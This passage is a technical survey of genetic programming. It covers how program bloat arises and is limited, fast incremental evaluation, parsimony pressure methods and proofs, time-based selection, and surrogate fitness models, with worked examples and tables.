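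In the first run, generation 312 was the first in which every program had a perfect score. The trees kept growing until the run reached the ceiling at generation 5,355, but the effective code stayed small, averaging 497 nodes. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 nodes, of which 111 affected the output. Another from generation 500 had 16,831 nodes, of which 141 affected the output. These were largely the same nodes as in the earlier tree, clustered around the root. By generation 4,000 the trees ranged from 843 to 328,723 nodes, but almost all of them shared a core of 82 effective nodes.

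### How constants protect the core

If one input of an AND is 0 on every test, the AND always outputs 0, so the branch on its other input cannot affect the result and is inviable. Likewise, an OR with an input that is always 1 always outputs 1, which makes its other branch inviable.

The language has no ready-made constants, so evolution has to build them, for example as (D0 AND D1) AND (D0 NOR D2), where D0, D1 and D2 are inputs. The left half is true only when D0 is 1 and the right half only when D0 is 0, so the expression is always 0. It stays 0 if crossover replaces D1 or D2 with any other branch, however large, but replacing one of the D0 leaves can break it. The code below a constant is therefore well protected but not completely safe. Langdon found that blocked branches explained only part of why crossover so rarely did damage, and that constants explained most of the rest.

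He explains the abundance of constants by information loss. For a node that outputs 1 on a share p of the 64 tests and 0 on a share q, he measures the information in its output as

S = −64 × (p log₂ p + q log₂ q)

An input is 1 on half the tests, which gives 64 bits. An AND of two different inputs is 1 on a quarter of them, so S = 64 × (¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415) = 51.92 bits. Joining more inputs with AND continues the loss:

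| Different inputs joined by AND | Share of tests with output 1 | Information in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 64 bits |
| 2 | 1/4 | 51.92 bits |
| 4 | 1/16 | 21.59 bits |
| 6 | 1/64 | 7.43 bits |

A gate can never output more information than its two inputs hold between them, and it usually outputs less, so deep nesting tends to produce constants, which carry no information. Some gates lose nothing. For example, the NAND of an input with itself flips the input and keeps all 64 bits. In a typical run, constants made up a few percent of all nodes after a few hundred generations, and this share then stayed fairly stable. Most of the code was below one of these nodes, because a single constant can sit on top of a huge branch.

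During the 500 generations after generation 312, 99.6% of children differed from their main parent, the one that supplied the root, only in code below a constant. Of these roughly 498 children per generation, an average of 1.9 lost their perfect score. Crossover changed the effective code of the other two or so, and an average of 0.8 of those lost their perfect score. Children whose effective code changed were thus about a hundred times as likely to lose their perfect score as the rest.

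### Growth from a few broken programs

Selection has no effect on size when every program has the same score, but this was true in only a third of the generations after generation 312. Another 28% had one broken program, and 18% had two.

Those few programs kept the trees growing because they were usually small, as the protection explanation predicts. Langdon examined 6,695 broken children of perfect parents in a typical run and found that 90% had a main parent of below-average size. Each broken program enters about 14 of the 1,000 tournaments that pick the next generation's parents and almost always loses.

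If one program in 500 is half the average size and leaves no children, the other 499 are on average 0.1% larger than the whole population. Repeated every generation, this increase doubles the average tree size in about 700 generations.

These measurements also suggest that protection was a stronger cause of growth than removal bias at this late stage, with constants providing much of the protection. As removal bias predicts, more of the broken children were smaller than their main parent (3,428) than larger (2,018), but this difference was much less important than the small size of the parents.

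### The limit to bloat

Langdon also switched selection off for many generations, and the average size wandered up and down, apparently at random. If every tree shrinks to a single leaf, crossover can only swap one leaf for another and can't make the trees grow again. With selection on, the population is unlikely to shrink that far, because small trees break more often and selection starts favouring large ones again.

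This suggests a size at which steady growth should end. In a tree of N nodes with a core of C effective nodes, crossover hits the core with probability C/N. A population of P programs therefore suffers about P × C/N such hits per generation. Once this falls well below one, most generations contain no broken programs and there is little left to push the size up. The balance should lie near

tree size = population size × core size

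For the first run, this gives 500 × 497 = 248,500 nodes. The runs with 500 programs hit the million-node limit too early to test the prediction, so Langdon ran ten populations of 50 for 100,000 generations without a size limit. If the core is no larger in these populations, growth should weaken at about 25,000 nodes.

All ten populations grew far beyond that and then shrank again. Their largest trees had between 3.6 million and 115 million nodes, but by the end of each run the average tree was between 0.01% and 6% of the size of the largest. The median of the average size, across all runs and generations, was 42,507 nodes. This is reasonable support for a loose limit, above which trees stop growing steadily but can still drift to enormous sizes. The test is imprecise because Langdon didn't know the core size in these runs, and only two of them ever solved the problem. The formula also ignores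 damage below constants, which caused more than two thirds of the broken children just after generation 312.

### Evaluating very large trees

An ordinary interpreter visits every node once for each of the 64 tests. For 500 trees of nearly a million nodes each, that is about 32 billion node evaluations per generation. At an assumed speed of 100 million evaluations a second, one generation would take more than five minutes, and 5,000 generations would take over 18 days.

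Langdon avoided most of this computation with a method by Riccardo Poli that runs all 64 tests at once. The computer stores each input as a 64-bit number with one bit per test. A single machine instruction then performs an AND on all 64 tests, so the same generation needs 500 million node evaluations and takes about five seconds.

This still leaves the cost proportional to tree size. Langdon (2021), in *Incremental Evaluation in Genetic Programming*, removed much of the remaining work by exploiting the fact that most crossovers change nothing. The method compares a child with its main parent, starting from the place where they differ:

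1. Compute the outputs of the old branch and its replacement on every test.
2. Move up one node and compute that node's output in both parent and child.
3. If the two outputs agree on every test, stop and give the child its parent's score.
4. Otherwise repeat from step 2 until reaching the root.

Stopping early is safe because the rest of the tree is identical in both programs. This holds only if the operations have no side effects, since a branch that altered shared memory could affect the output by another route. Stopping early also doesn't change the course of evolution, because every child gets the same score that a full evaluation would give it. Langdon reports that run time became almost proportional to the number of generations, even as the trees grew.

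Langdon (2022), in *A Trillion Genetic Programming Instructions per Second*, puts the saving at two or three orders of magnitude in large populations whose programs behave alike. Copying the trees during crossover then became the slowest step. A child's score can be computed from its parents alone, so Langdon also scored children before building them and built only those that would become parents themselves.

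The figure of a trillion operations per second in the title includes operations that the program skipped, and it comes from the fastest run. The median was 0.65 trillion. Incremental evaluation reduces the computation that bloat requires, but it depends on the redundancy that bloat creates, so it saves much less early in a run, when most children behave differently from their parents.

### Runs of a million generations

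The multiplexer allows only 65 different scores, so a population soon has no improvements left to find. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, switched to fitting the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x² at 48 points. The score was the average error, which a program can keep reducing by tiny amounts. They used smaller populations to leave memory for larger trees:

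| Programs | Runs | How the runs ended |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | all reached a limit of 15 million nodes, after 2,323 to 11,750 generations |
| 500 | 6 | all ran out of memory, with a limit of 400 million nodes |
| 48 | 11 | four reached a million generations and seven ran out of memory |

The largest trees in the runs with 48 programs had almost 400 million nodes. Langdon and Banzhaf report that these runs took a median of 39 hours and a mean of 62 on a server that could perform up to 139 billion operations a second. If all 48 trees had been that large, a single generation would have needed about 920 billion operations. At top speed, the server could do that in under seven seconds, but the ordinary interpreter assumed above would take more than two and a half hours. Langdon and Banzhaf later used incremental evaluation to produce programs of more than two billion instructions (*Long-Term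 Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, 2022).

The 2019 runs confirm that very weak selection can sustain growth. In the first run with 500 programs, the last improvement came at generation 108,763. Over the remaining 2,819 generations, an average of only 0.38 programs per generation were inferior, yet the average tree doubled in size. By the earlier calculation, inferior programs about a third smaller than average would be enough to cause this growth.

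It is still unknown whether bloat must eventually stop on a problem like this. Trees stopped growing and began to fluctuate randomly in size in only a few unsuccessful runs with tiny populations. In the other runs, crossover between enormous trees still produced occasional improvements and did enough damage to offspring to give larger trees an advantage.

In one of the runs with 48 programs, the best program from generation 19 onwards returned 0.0769947 for every input. This was close to the right answer at only four of the 48 points. Earlier programs had come close at more points, but they died out because their average error was larger. Langdon and Banzhaf measured success by the number of close answers, while selection used the average error, so the search kept programs that were worse by the measure of success. This mismatch did not cause the million generations of growth that followed,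 since trees also grew in the runs that fitted the polynomial well.

### Changes that never reach the output

Incremental evaluation works because a change deep in a tree often disappears on the way to the root, which Langdon calls failed disruption propagation. In arithmetic this can happen through rounding. Suppose a mutation changes a value from 0.4 to 0.5, the next three operations each multiply it by 0.001, and a fourth adds 0.9. In 32-bit arithmetic the result is the same as before the mutation, because the remaining difference is too small to change the stored sum.

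Langdon, Petke and Clark (2021), in *Dissipative Polynomials*, tested whether only evolved programs are this robust. They generated ten random expressions of 25,001 nodes, using only addition and multiplication, and replaced one random branch in each. Nine of the ten changes had no effect on the output at any of 1,001 test points. The other change, which was the closest to the root at 47 levels down, altered 26 of the results very slightly. On average, the effect of a change travelled about 100 levels towards the root. Evolution can't have caused these expressions' robustness, because it had no part in making them.

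Changes inside a tree can also fail to reach its output when the arithmetic is exact. In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved ten large trees to produce the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Half of them got all 20 test cases right. He then disturbed the value at every node on every test. Of the 9,743,720 disturbances, 99.7% left the output unchanged. Replacing a value with a random integer had much the same effect as adding 1 to it.

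Some of the disturbances ended at a multiplication by zero. Most of the others ended at a function that looks up one of the program's earlier answers and returns a default value if the requested position is invalid, so changing one invalid position to another has no effect. The share of disturbances that survived fell by a factor of e (about 2.7) every three to five levels, or a hundredfold over 14 to 23 levels.

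Langdon reports that human-written C and C++ programs can also tolerate many changes to their source code, and that deeply nested code tends to be more robust.

In *Open-Ended Evolution with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2025) evolved lists of up to four million instructions, rather than trees, to predict a chaotic time series. Runs lasted up to 100,000 generations and typically still produced hundreds of improvements late on. Langdon (2026) reports in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming* that long programs with good scores were usually robust to both crossover and mutation, even though almost all their instructions lost no information and only moved it between registers. Robustness therefore doesn't require information loss at every step, although the simplest account of trees might suggest that it does.

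### Improving deep programs

This robustness is a handicap for a search that has to improve a large program. A change that doesn't reach the output doesn't affect the score, so selection can't keep it if it's good or remove it if it's bad. Changes to most parts of a big tree don't reach the output. Evolved trees have roughly the shape of random ones, whose depth is about √(2π × size), so a tree of 82,000 nodes is around 720 levels deep.

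More tests help only a little. If the chance that a change survives falls by a factor of e every k levels, and tests detect changes independently, then n tests can detect changes down to a depth of roughly k × ln n. With k between three and five, as in the Fibonacci trees, a thousand times as many tests would reach only 21 to 35 levels deeper. Choosing tests well may help more, and so may testing parts of the program separately, as software engineers do with unit tests.

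In *Evolving Open Complexity* (2021), Langdon proposes building large systems from many shallow programs placed side by side, with most of their code within 10 to 100 levels of the environment that determines their fitness. He illustrates the idea with 1,300 small programs that average about nine levels deep, but he didn't evolve them as a working system. In the long runs, depth slowed improvement but didn't always stop it. One population of 48 found a better polynomial at generation 752,071, in a tree of more than 13 million nodes.

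## Experiments that put program size or running time into the fitness

Size did not affect the score in Langdon's long runs, so a tree of 13 million nodes was at no disadvantage to a tree of 100. A designer can make size count by using parsimony pressure, which usually keeps programs smaller but can also make good programs harder to find. A shorter program also isn't always faster.

### Ways to charge for size

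The oldest forms of parsimony pressure are simple to state:

- A fixed penalty replaces the fitness f with f − c × length, where the constant c is the price of one node.
- Tie-breaking by size, or lexicographic parsimony pressure, prefers the shorter program only if two programs have the same fitness.
- Two-objective selection treats fitness and size as separate goals. One program beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one.
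- A hard limit bars any program above a certain size or depth.

The four programs from the Price's theorem example have lengths 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitness 1, 2, 2 and 3. They show how much the choice matters. The table identifies each program by its length.

| Rule | Order of preference |
|---|---|
| No size control | 40, then 20 and 30 equal, then 10 |
| Tie-breaking | 40, 20, 30, 10 |
| Penalty, c = 0.02 | 40, 20, 30, 10 |
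| Penalty, c = 0.06 | 20, 40, 10, 30 |
| Penalty, c = 0.15 | 10, 20, 30, 40 |
| Two objectives | 10, 20 and 40 equal, ahead of 30 |
| Limit of 35 nodes | 20 and 30 equal, then 10 |

The best program ranks first only while c is below 0.05, and above 0.1 the worst program wins. If c is too small, programs still bloat, and if it is too large, they shrink until they are tiny and useless. The right value depends on the problem and the language, so designers usually find it by trial. *SymboLLM-FE* (2026), which evolves new columns for data tables with the help of a language model, still chooses c this way. It tries six values from 0.005 to 0.05 and keeps the one with the lowest prediction error on validation data.

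Breaking fitness ties in favor of the smaller program needs no penalty constant. Luke and Panait (2002), in *Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure*, report two experiments in which this rule reduced tree size while maintaining good fitness, particularly when combined with a depth limit. In a tournament with whole-number scores, the rule is equivalent to a very small size penalty. If the penalty c is 0.0001 per node and no two programs differ by 10,000 nodes or more, size can never outweigh one point of fitness. When the score is an average error, exact ties are rare and the rule has little effect, unless the designer groups similar scores into ranks and breaks ties within each rank.

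A different weakness of two-objective selection is that part of the population may consist of tiny programs that solve nothing. No program can beat the best one-node program, because every other program is either larger or no better at the task.

Hard limits also have side effects. Many systems replace an oversized child with a copy of its parent. Parents close to the limit have the most oversized children, so they are copied most often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Systems can avoid this copying by giving oversized children a score of zero or by trying the crossover again. The type of limit also affects tree shape, as depth limits tend to produce bushy trees and size limits tend to produce stringy ones.

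Riccardo Poli's 2003 Tarpeian method gives a score of zero to a random selection of longer-than-average programs. The search never runs these programs, so the method saves evaluation time as well as discouraging length.

### The penalty that keeps average size steady

Price's theorem provides a way to calculate c instead of guessing it. Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, set the penalty so that selection neither lengthens nor shortens programs on average. Expected growth is zero when length has no covariance with the penalised fitness:

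Cov(length, f − c × length) = Cov(length, f) − c × Var(length) = 0

c = Cov(length, f) / Var(length)

For the four programs, the covariance is 7.5 and the variance of the lengths is 125, so c = 0.06.

| Length | Fitness | Penalty | Penalised fitness | Share of children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 30% |

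Weighting the lengths by the shares of children gives a mean of 25, the same as before. Without the penalty, it would have risen to 28.75.

The search recalculates c every generation because the covariance and variance change. If longer programs score worse than shorter ones, c becomes negative and the rule rewards length, so it prevents shrinkage as well as growth.

The same equation can steer the average towards a chosen size. For a change of d nodes in one generation, the penalty is

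c = (Cov(length, f) − d × mean fitness) / (Var(length) − d × mean length)

For growth of one node, this gives (7.5 − 2) / (125 − 25) = 0.055, and the expected mean size in the next generation is 26 nodes. In 500-generation runs on the six-bit multiplexer, Poli and McPhee held the average size at 150 nodes, raised it by one node per generation, and made it follow a sine wave.

The calculation assumes that a program's share of the children is proportional to its penalised fitness. Tournaments use only the ranking of programs, so the result holds less exactly for them. With c = 0.06 and tournaments of two, the four programs happen to keep a mean of 25 nodes. With tournaments of seven, the 20-node program wins 87% of the time and the expected mean falls to 22.4. The rule controls only the average size, so individual programs can still be much longer. It also doesn't help choose the best average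 size for the problem.

### Proofs about a very simple search

*Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming* (Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues, 2018) proves how long a search is expected to take with and without size control, whereas experiments can show only that size control helped in particular runs. The proof is for (1+1) GP, an algorithm simple enough to analyse. It keeps one program at a time, makes a mutated copy, and replaces the program with the copy unless the copy scores worse. Each mutation inserts, deletes or relabels a random leaf, and the algorithm applies either one mutation per copy or a random number that averages two.

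The "programs" are trees that no computer ever runs. Each leaf is one of n variables, such as x1, or the negation of one, and the inner nodes only hold the tree together. The score counts the variables that meet a condition:

- In the ORDER problem, a variable counts if it appears in the tree and no negation of it comes earlier, reading from left to right.
- In the MAJORITY problem, a variable counts if it appears at least once and at least as often as its negation.

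A tree with the leaves x1, not-x1, not-x2, x2 scores 1 on ORDER and 2 on MAJORITY. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2019) explain in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming* that ORDER imitates conditional statements, where one piece of code can prevent another from running, while MAJORITY imitates programs whose parts add up to the answer, as in formula fitting.

The table gives the expected number of mutated copies the search tries before reaching a perfect score. T is the number of leaves in the starting tree, and M is the largest size the tree reaches during the run. Θ marks a result that is exact up to a constant factor, O an upper bound and Ω a lower bound.

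| Problem | With tie-breaking by size | Without size control |
|---|---|---|
| ORDER | Θ(T + n log n) | O(n × M) |
| MAJORITY | Θ(T + n log n) | O(T log T + n log³ n) and Ω(T + n log n) |

The bound for ORDER without size control is useful only to someone who already knows how large the tree will grow, which is the hard part of the question. For MAJORITY, Doerr and colleagues removed that requirement by proving limits on the growth. With 1,000 variables, log³ n is about 48 times log n. If the starting tree is small, bloat can slow this search by at most about that factor, ignoring constants, and it may slow it much less.

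On MAJORITY, a preference for small size can guide the search. Suppose a tree contains x1 once and its negation four times. Deleting one negation doesn't change the score, because the negations still outnumber x1. If ties go to the smaller tree, the search keeps every such deletion and rejects insertions that don't improve the score. Without this tie-breaking, it accepts both, and the balance between x1 and its negation drifts up and down.

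Tie-breaking can still let in some redundant code. If the algorithm makes several changes at once, a useless leaf can enter the tree along with a useful one, much as in Tackett's account of hitchhiking introns. The bounds are on the number of evaluations, so they don't include the extra time it takes to evaluate larger trees.

These proofs apply to a search with no population and no crossover, so they don't establish how much size control helps ordinary genetic programming. Small programs also do unusually well on both problems, because each variable adds its point to the score separately and the search never has to build a large piece of code before the score can improve. According to Lissovoi and Oliveto, later proofs for trees that compute actual Boolean functions show that (1+1) GP can efficiently evolve a program that checks whether all its inputs are true, but not one that computes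 parity.

### Can size control block progress?

The main objection to penalising size is that a search can reach some good programs only through longer programs that are no fitter than their parents. Suppose a 20-node program has a fitness of 2, a 30-node program has a fitness of 3, and the only route between them passes through a 25-node program with a fitness of 2. With a penalty of 0.06 per node, their scores are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.5. The 30-node program still scores higher than the 20-node one, but the search has to pass through a program that scores lower than both. Breaking ties in favour of the shorter program causes the same problem, since the 25-node program loses to its 20-node parent.

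Size control can also remove the protection that idle code provides. But a change that makes no difference can't improve a program either, so this protection also hinders the search for better programs, as it did in Langdon's huge trees.

Chu and Rowe (2008), in *Crossover operators to control size growth in linear GP*, object that a hard size limit excludes every good solution above it, while a size penalty with the wrong constant may cause the search to miss good long solutions. *EvoSpeak* (2025), on using language models to make evolved decision rules easier to understand, adds that strong size control may reduce the variety in a population or discard useful building blocks too early. These warnings are reasonable, but they don't establish how often size control causes a search to get stuck.

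However, a search can take the two steps at once. The version of (1+1) GP with a random number of changes makes at least two changes in 63% of its copies, although the chance that they are the right two may be tiny. A population can also keep a few longer programs for a while, because a program that loses most tournaments may still win one against weak opponents.

Another reply is to let programs grow when growth pays. Silva tested two such methods:

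- Dynamic Limits sets a maximum size or depth for each program, and raises or lowers it depending on the best solution found so far.
- Resource-Limited GP sets a maximum for the total number of nodes in the population. If there aren't enough nodes for everyone, some programs are dropped and the population shrinks. The total can rise or fall with the population's average fitness.

She compared the two methods on fitting a polynomial, the Santa Fe ant, five-bit parity and the 11-bit multiplexer. Dynamic Limits was more efficient across the four problems. Both controlled bloat and matched some of the best existing methods without an extra constant to tune. This is decent evidence that controlling size needn't ruin a search, at least on standard test problems.

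Dynamic operator equalisation also allows growth selectively. It sorts programs into bins by size and gives more places to the bins whose programs had the best average fitness in the previous generation. Its weakness is that the search may evaluate a child and then discard it because its bin is full.

Some designers want short programs mainly because they expect them to work better on new data. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this by deriving an upper bound on the error of an evolved formula. One term of the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tree structures that the size and depth limits allow. If each extra node multiplied that number by six, as it nearly does for the ant programs, it would add about 1.8 to the logarithm. But a looser bound doesn't mean the actual error is larger, and in earlier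 experiments, reducing the size of formulas didn't always prevent overfitting.

*Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) penalizes program length only when it detects overfitting. As an indicator of overfitting, it uses the correlation between fitness on the training data and fitness on separate validation data. It sets the covariance-based penalty so that average program length falls during overfitting, and otherwise lets programs grow. This reduced overfitting on two real-world datasets.

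### When a short program is slow

Size is also a poor measure of running time if some operations take much longer than others. In *Evolving Simple and Accurate Symbolic Regression Models via Asynchronous Parallel Computing*, Sambo, Azad and colleagues (2021) compare sin(x) with 9x + 6x + 3x + 2x + x. As a tree, the sum has 17 nodes and sin(x) has two, so a per-node penalty is more than eight times as large for the sum. But the sum requires only four multiplications and four additions, and Sambo and colleagues consider it less work to compute than the sine, which a computer has to approximate with a longer calculation.

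A designer who wants fast programs but penalises length is using a proxy, and selection may favour short programs with slow operations. Length and running time can also diverge because of how the search runs its programs. With incremental evaluation, Langdon's very large trees took little more time to score as they grew, so a size penalty would have mostly penalised code that the computer skipped.

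Neither program size nor running time captures everything people call complexity. Sambo and colleagues point out that sin(9x) and sin(2x) have the same size, but sin(9x) fluctuates much faster. A formula that fluctuates rapidly can fit noise in the training data even if it is short and quick to evaluate.

### A race between programs

Sambo and colleagues made programs race instead of adding a time penalty. In asynchronous parallel genetic programming, several processor threads evaluate different programs at once, and each program can join the breeding population as soon as its evaluation ends. Selection still depends only on accuracy, but a faster program can become a parent earlier.

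Suppose two equally accurate programs start their evaluations together, and one takes 2 milliseconds and the other 8. If ten threads are running and an average evaluation takes 3 milliseconds, about 20 other evaluations finish in the 6 milliseconds after the fast program finishes and before the slow one does. If the search breeds a new child each time an evaluation finishes, the fast program has about 20 chances to become a parent before the slow one has any. The slow program can still become a parent if it is accurate enough to win tournaments after its evaluation finishes.

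The researchers compared the race with standard genetic programming and with a version that controlled size, on six formula-fitting problems:

| Compared with | Accuracy of the race's formulas | Complexity of the race's formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Standard genetic programming | significantly better on all six | lower |
| Genetic programming with size control | significantly better on all six | higher |

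The race also needed fewer evaluations than either alternative to reach a target score on the training data. Size control produced the simplest formulas, but they were less accurate on the test data. This supports the objection that size control can do harm when the goal is accuracy. A designer who needs the smallest possible formula might still choose it.

Sambo and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the measure or the race by applying four established methods of size control to evaluation time instead. Controlling time worked better than controlling size, but the race still gave more accurate formulas, while allowing more complexity. Controlling time instead of size therefore explains only part of the gain. Some of it may come from the changed order of breeding. A race in which programs arrived after random delays would help to show how much.

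In another test, all the programs in the starting population had the same size, so differences in evaluation time came mainly from the operations they used. This improved the results of every method, including those that ignored time, so part of the benefit must have come from something other than these time differences. The researchers suggest it came from the greater variety of functions in the starting population.

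Running time is also harder to measure than size, because the same program can take more or less time depending on what else the machine is doing, while its node count stays the same.

### Search algorithms evolved under a time limit

Counting steps avoids this noise. In *Have Your Spaghetti and Eat it Too*, Wolfson, Zakov and colleagues evolved programs that find a given number in an array. They wrote a loop by hand and let evolution supply the code inside it. They used a fixed number of passes through the loop as a time limit and did not include running time in the score.

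For an unsorted array of n numbers, the loop ran n times. For a sorted array, it ran only log₂ n times, rounded up. With 100 numbers that is seven passes, so a program that examined one position after another could check only seven of them. The limit thus turned slowness into wrong answers, which the score did measure:

score = average distance from the correct position × (1 − 0.5 × share of exact answers)

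Lower scores are better. A program that misses by two positions on average and is exactly right 30% of the time scores 2 × 0.85 = 1.7. Partial credit for near misses let the search improve programs before it had found a working algorithm.

In the unsorted version, 46 of 50 runs produced a correct program, including three that found one in the random starting population. One solution moved to the next position on each pass until it found the key, then left its answer unchanged for the remaining passes. It also kept updating a variable that had no effect on the answer, so even this very short program contained non-effective code.

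The sorted version was harder. Wolfson and colleagues obtained 35 correct programs from 50 runs. The successful runs took between 22 and 3,632 generations and lasted two days on average and up to six. Seven other runs produced programs that failed on only one key, usually the first or last in the array. The correct programs made no errors on arrays of up to 5,000 numbers, although the search had used arrays of at most 100.

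After simplifying one of these programs by hand from 50 nodes to 14, the researchers recognised binary search. It keeps two boundaries, checks the number halfway between them, and moves one boundary to the middle depending on whether the key is larger. For an array of eight numbers with the key at position 5, counting from 0, it works like this:

| Pass | Boundaries before | Position checked | Result | Boundaries after | Current answer |
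|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 7 | 3 | key is larger | 3 and 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 and 7 | 5 | key is not larger | 3 and 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | 4 | key is larger | 4 and 5 | 5 |

When the key is larger, the program sets its answer to the upper boundary. On the last pass, this gives the right answer if the key is just above the position checked, though it looks odd on the first pass.

Evolution had considerable help with this. The language included a ready-made instruction for the midpoint of the two boundaries, which started at the ends of the array. A further version replaced the midpoint instruction with basic arithmetic for building one. The runs also don't isolate the effect of the time limit, because the slower version used unsorted arrays, on which binary search doesn't work.

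Wolfson and colleagues deliberately left out a size penalty, but they limited trees to a depth of ten. They cited reports that size penalties have harmful effects, and they wanted to develop tools for analysing evolved code of any size. The correct programs for sorted arrays ranged from 42 to 244 nodes, and all received the same score because the limit on loop passes ignored the work done in each pass.

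## Learned approximations of an expensive fitness function

A surrogate predicts a program's score from the scores of past programs, which reduces the number of full evaluations. This is useful when the simulation around the program takes up most of the evaluation time, because shorter programs then don't save much.

*Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists evaluation times that show why a learned approximation is attractive. Checking a new method of multiplying 4 × 4 matrices takes about 0.7 milliseconds, but simulating five seconds of traffic in a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours, and testing a fast-charging schedule on a real battery takes about four days.

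Some fitness functions take so long to evaluate that the search can't run enough full evaluations to fit a surrogate. According to Jin, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation*, a quadratic model of n parameters has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients, and the standard fitting method needs at least that many evaluated examples. That is 91 examples for 12 parameters and 5,151 for 100. At ten hours each, 5,151 evaluations would take almost six years on one machine.

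It can also happen because an accurate surrogate takes nearly as much computation as the evaluation it replaces. A surrogate that must run each program on 90% of the test cases to predict the rest can save at most 10% of that computation.

### Convergence to a false optimum

A fast surrogate can mislead the search toward a false optimum, Jin's term for a point that is an optimum of the model but not of the original function. Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002), in *A framework for evolutionary optimization with approximate fitness functions*, studied what happens when evolution relies on a model with a false optimum. A patent on their method, Honda Research Institute Europe's *Approximate fitness functions*, describes the experiments in detail.

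The researchers used mathematical functions with known answers, so they could compare the model's predictions with the true values. They first ran evolution on the Ackley function of two parameters, a bumpy surface with its lowest point at the origin, and saved 600 points from the run. They trained a small neural network on those points and started a new search that used only the network's predictions. The network had a false minimum near (1, −4), and the search converged there. In the function's usual form, the true value at that point is about 8.8, compared with 0 at the origin.

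This happened because the training points were poorly distributed. A search concentrates its samples in the regions it explores, so the network had little data on the rest of the space. The same thing happened with 150 points from the Rosenbrock function, which has a long curved valley. The network's minimum lay in an area where the true value was very large.

Adding 150 random points to the training data removed the false minima from both models, and the search then found near-optimal solutions. But this didn't work for versions of the functions with 12 parameters. With 450 random points added to the existing 1,000, the networks fitted the training data well, yet the search still converged to wrong answers. In 12 dimensions, 450 points cover very little of the space, since even a grid with two values per parameter has 4,096 points.

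### Re-evaluating a share of the candidates

The remedy was to keep using the true function for some candidates. In the 12-parameter tests, each generation had 12 children, and the best three became parents. The researchers varied how many children the search scored with the true function, and compared choosing those children at random with choosing the ones the network rated highest.

When the children to check were chosen at random on the Ackley function, the search needed true evaluations of at least nine out of 12 to converge correctly. Checking the children the network ranked highest worked much better, since an overrated child does harm only if it ranks high enough to become a parent. But checking just the top three may not be enough. If the network wrongly ranks four poor children at the top, the search checks and demotes three of them, and the fourth becomes a parent unchecked.

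The patent gives these averages over ten runs on the Ackley function, apparently all for the favourites:

| Network | True evaluations needed for an accurate reported score | True evaluations needed for a near-optimal solution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Retrained on the new results | 2 of 12 | about 6 of 12 |

The two columns differ because a few checks can reveal that the current solution is poor without leading the search to a better one. On the Rosenbrock function, finding a near-optimal solution required six true evaluations with a fixed network and five with retraining. *Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin and Rasheed, 2005) reports that a search that checks the candidates with the best predicted fitness must check about half of all candidates to converge correctly.

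A search can also evaluate whole generations with the true function and leave others to the network, which suits computers that evaluate many candidates in parallel. The patent recommends true evaluation for more than half of the generations if the model has false minima. It also proposes adjusting this share during the run:

1. At the end of each cycle of several generations, compare the network's predictions with the true scores from that cycle.
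2. If the error is large, use the true function for more generations in the next cycle. If it is small, use it for fewer, but for at least one, so that there is always a fresh measurement of the error.
3. Retrain the network, giving most weight to points in the region where the search is likely to go next.

The cycles have to be short because the model's error in the region the population has left doesn't reliably predict its error in the region the population is entering. Jin notes that a fixed schedule can cause strong oscillations in the search when the model's errors are large.

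If only the candidates with the best predicted scores are checked, a good candidate with a poor prediction may never get a true evaluation. Jin and Rasheed list several alternatives, including checking the candidates with the most uncertain predictions. Another is to check the candidates with the lowest f − ασ, where f is the predicted score (lower is better), σ is its uncertainty, and α sets the weight of uncertainty. With α = 1, a candidate with a prediction of 11 ± 4 gets a value of 7 and is checked before one with a prediction of 10 ± 1, which gets 9.

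### Why programs are harder to approximate

The candidates in these tests were lists of two or 12 numbers. Lists that are close together usually have similar scores, so a model can estimate a new score from nearby ones. Tan, Jin and colleagues point out in *Informative Decision Situation Selection for Phenotypic Characterization-Based Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming* that programs vary in length, whereas standard surrogates need input of a fixed size. It is also harder to tell which programs are close together than which lists are.

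Factory scheduling provides a simple example. When a machine becomes free, a dispatching rule calculates a number for each waiting job, and the machine takes the job with the highest number. Let PT be a job's processing time and W the amount of work waiting at the job's next machine. The rule 0 − PT takes the shortest job first. The table compares it with three other rules:

| Rule | Job it takes first | Distance from 0 − PT as a tree |
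|---|---|---|
| 0 + PT | longest | 0.33 |
| 1 / PT | shortest | 0.67 |
| (0 − PT) + 0 × W | shortest | 1.00 |

The distances range from 0 for identical trees to 1, and are calculated by comparing the trees node by node from the root. If both roots have two branches, the distance is the average of three numbers: 0 if the root operations match or 1 if they don't, and the distances between the two pairs of corresponding branches. Two leaves have a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and a leaf always has a distance of 1 from a larger branch.

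By this measure, the rule closest to 0 − PT does the opposite, because one edit reversed its behaviour. The second rule behaves the same as 0 − PT but is written differently. The third is as far away as possible, although it only adds code that has no effect. A surrogate based on this distance would therefore predict the score of 0 − PT from the wrong rule.

### Comparing programs by what they do

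Hildebrandt and Branke (2014), in *On Using Surrogates with Genetic Programming*, avoided this problem by comparing dispatching rules by their decisions. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect 100 situations in which a machine has to choose between waiting jobs.
2. Rank the jobs in each situation with a reference rule, in this case a good rule that people designed by hand.
3. Find which job the new rule picks in each situation, and write down that job's rank under the reference rule.
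4. Find the most similar list of ranks among the last 1,000 fully evaluated rules, and use that rule's score as the prediction.

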